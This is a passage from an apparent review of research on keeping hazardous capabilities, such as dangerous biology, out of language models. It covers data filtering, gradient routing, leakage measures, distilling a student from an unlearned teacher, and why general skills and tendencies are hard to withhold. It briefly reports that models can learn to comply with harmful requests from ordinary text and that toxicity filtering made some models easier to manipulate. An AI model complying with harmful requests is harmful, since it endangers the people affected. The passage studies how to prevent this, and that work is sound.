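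Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion training tokens, or about 137 million. The weakly filtered model needed 62% as much biology text as the original training set contained, so its general knowledge helped relatively little. A model of similar size in *DETER* needed 0.12 million tokens after document filtering, about 700 times fewer. The two experiments differ in many ways, but the biology experiment used Wikipedia for both the original training and the fine-tuning, so its models had no new style to learn. We would expect such a large gap if much of the quick recovery in *DETER* came from learning how medical articles are written.

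Shilov and colleagues also measured how much of the unwanted capability escaped into the rest of the network when labels were missing. They trained models on stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove Spanish:

leakage = (Spanish tokens that would teach an ordinary model as much) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens in training)

In a model with 64 million weights, the remaining network learned only as much from 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens as an ordinary model would have learned from 965,000, a leakage of about 0.7%. With filtering, leakage would be 100%, because a filtered model learns normally from whatever the filter misses. Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million weights, but these are very small models, and the trend may not continue in the largest ones.

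### Training a new model on an unlearned model's answers

Distillation is another way to leave a capability out. A new network, the student, starts from random weights and learns to reproduce the output probabilities of an existing network, the teacher. A teacher that has unlearned a capability may still have traces of it in its weights, but the student does not inherit those weights, so in principle it can learn only what the teacher's outputs reveal.

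In 2025, Lee and colleagues trained a new network, the student, on the outputs of a teacher network that had unlearned a capability. According to Rathi and Radford, the student could match a model trained only on harmless data. O'Brien and colleagues describe the experiment as a proof of concept, with models of up to 500 million weights and at most 500 steps of fine-tuning to bring the capability back. The result suggests that a student can learn the teacher's remaining abilities without acquiring the unlearned one. Success depends on how thoroughly the teacher's outputs hide that capability, since even the probabilities of answers the teacher does not choose can carry information about it.

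### Separation found and separation built

Gradient routing shows that a network can keep most of its knowledge of biology in a small set of weights and work well without them. The researchers imposed this arrangement, so the result does not show that ordinary training produces it. Evidence for separation in ordinary networks has to come from experiments such as the study of 46 tasks, in which the researchers did not control where the model stored what it learned.

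Filtering does not show how an ordinary network arranges its capabilities either. A model that can learn general science without medicine may still use many of the same neurons for both when it learns them together. But filtering does show that the rest of the model does not depend on such sharing. If biology and other subjects gained a lot from sharing weights, keeping them apart should have taken more than the 5% extra compute that routing needed.

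Absorption is a partial exception, because the researchers did not impose all of it. After training their bilingual model with correct labels, Shilov and colleagues gave it new Spanish text with all weights free to change. The text produced relatively larger updates in the designated weights than in the others. Once part of a network specialises, related material apparently tends to strengthen that part. The experiment does not show whether specialisation would have begun without the labels.

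### Facts and general skills

Medicine and hazardous biology are favourable cases for this kind of experiment because much of the relevant knowledge consists of specific facts in a limited set of documents. A general skill can develop from many kinds of data, so withholding some of that data may not prevent it. In a simple example, Cloud and colleagues trained networks to compress images of handwritten digits and then reconstruct them. When a network was trained only on the digits 0 to 4, its compressed codes also preserved enough detail to reconstruct 5 to 9.

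Routing did separate the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9 when the researchers also penalised large values in the codes. They trained one network on all ten digits and reserved half of each code for each group. A new decoder given only the half reserved for 5 to 9 could reconstruct those digits, but it produced almost the same image for every digit from 0 to 4. Building separation into a network can therefore work even when leaving out the data does not.

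Language models can also pick up skills from data that seems to be about something else. Marosi and Antal's chess models learned much of how to answer a check without training on the replies. Rathi and Radford mention that GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, learned some basic French from short phrases scattered through English pages.

Tendencies may be even harder to leave out. O'Brien and colleagues contrast their results with earlier attempts to make models safer by filtering out toxic text, which sometimes made the models easier to manipulate. They suggest that a model needs precise knowledge to answer a technical question, but not to be rude or to comply with a harmful request. If so, it can learn such behaviour from ordinary text, and it may need to see examples to learn to avoid it.

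None of these experiments withheld a skill as general as arithmetic or persuasion from a language model. A filter for arithmetic would have to catch prices, dates and sports scores in ordinary news, and removing so much text could harm even abilities that don't depend on arithmetic. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier selects tokens by subject rather than by how much each token contributes to the capability, which is what matters. They propose measuring that contribution and filtering on it, which would be a better way to withhold a skill that a model can learn from text on many subjects.
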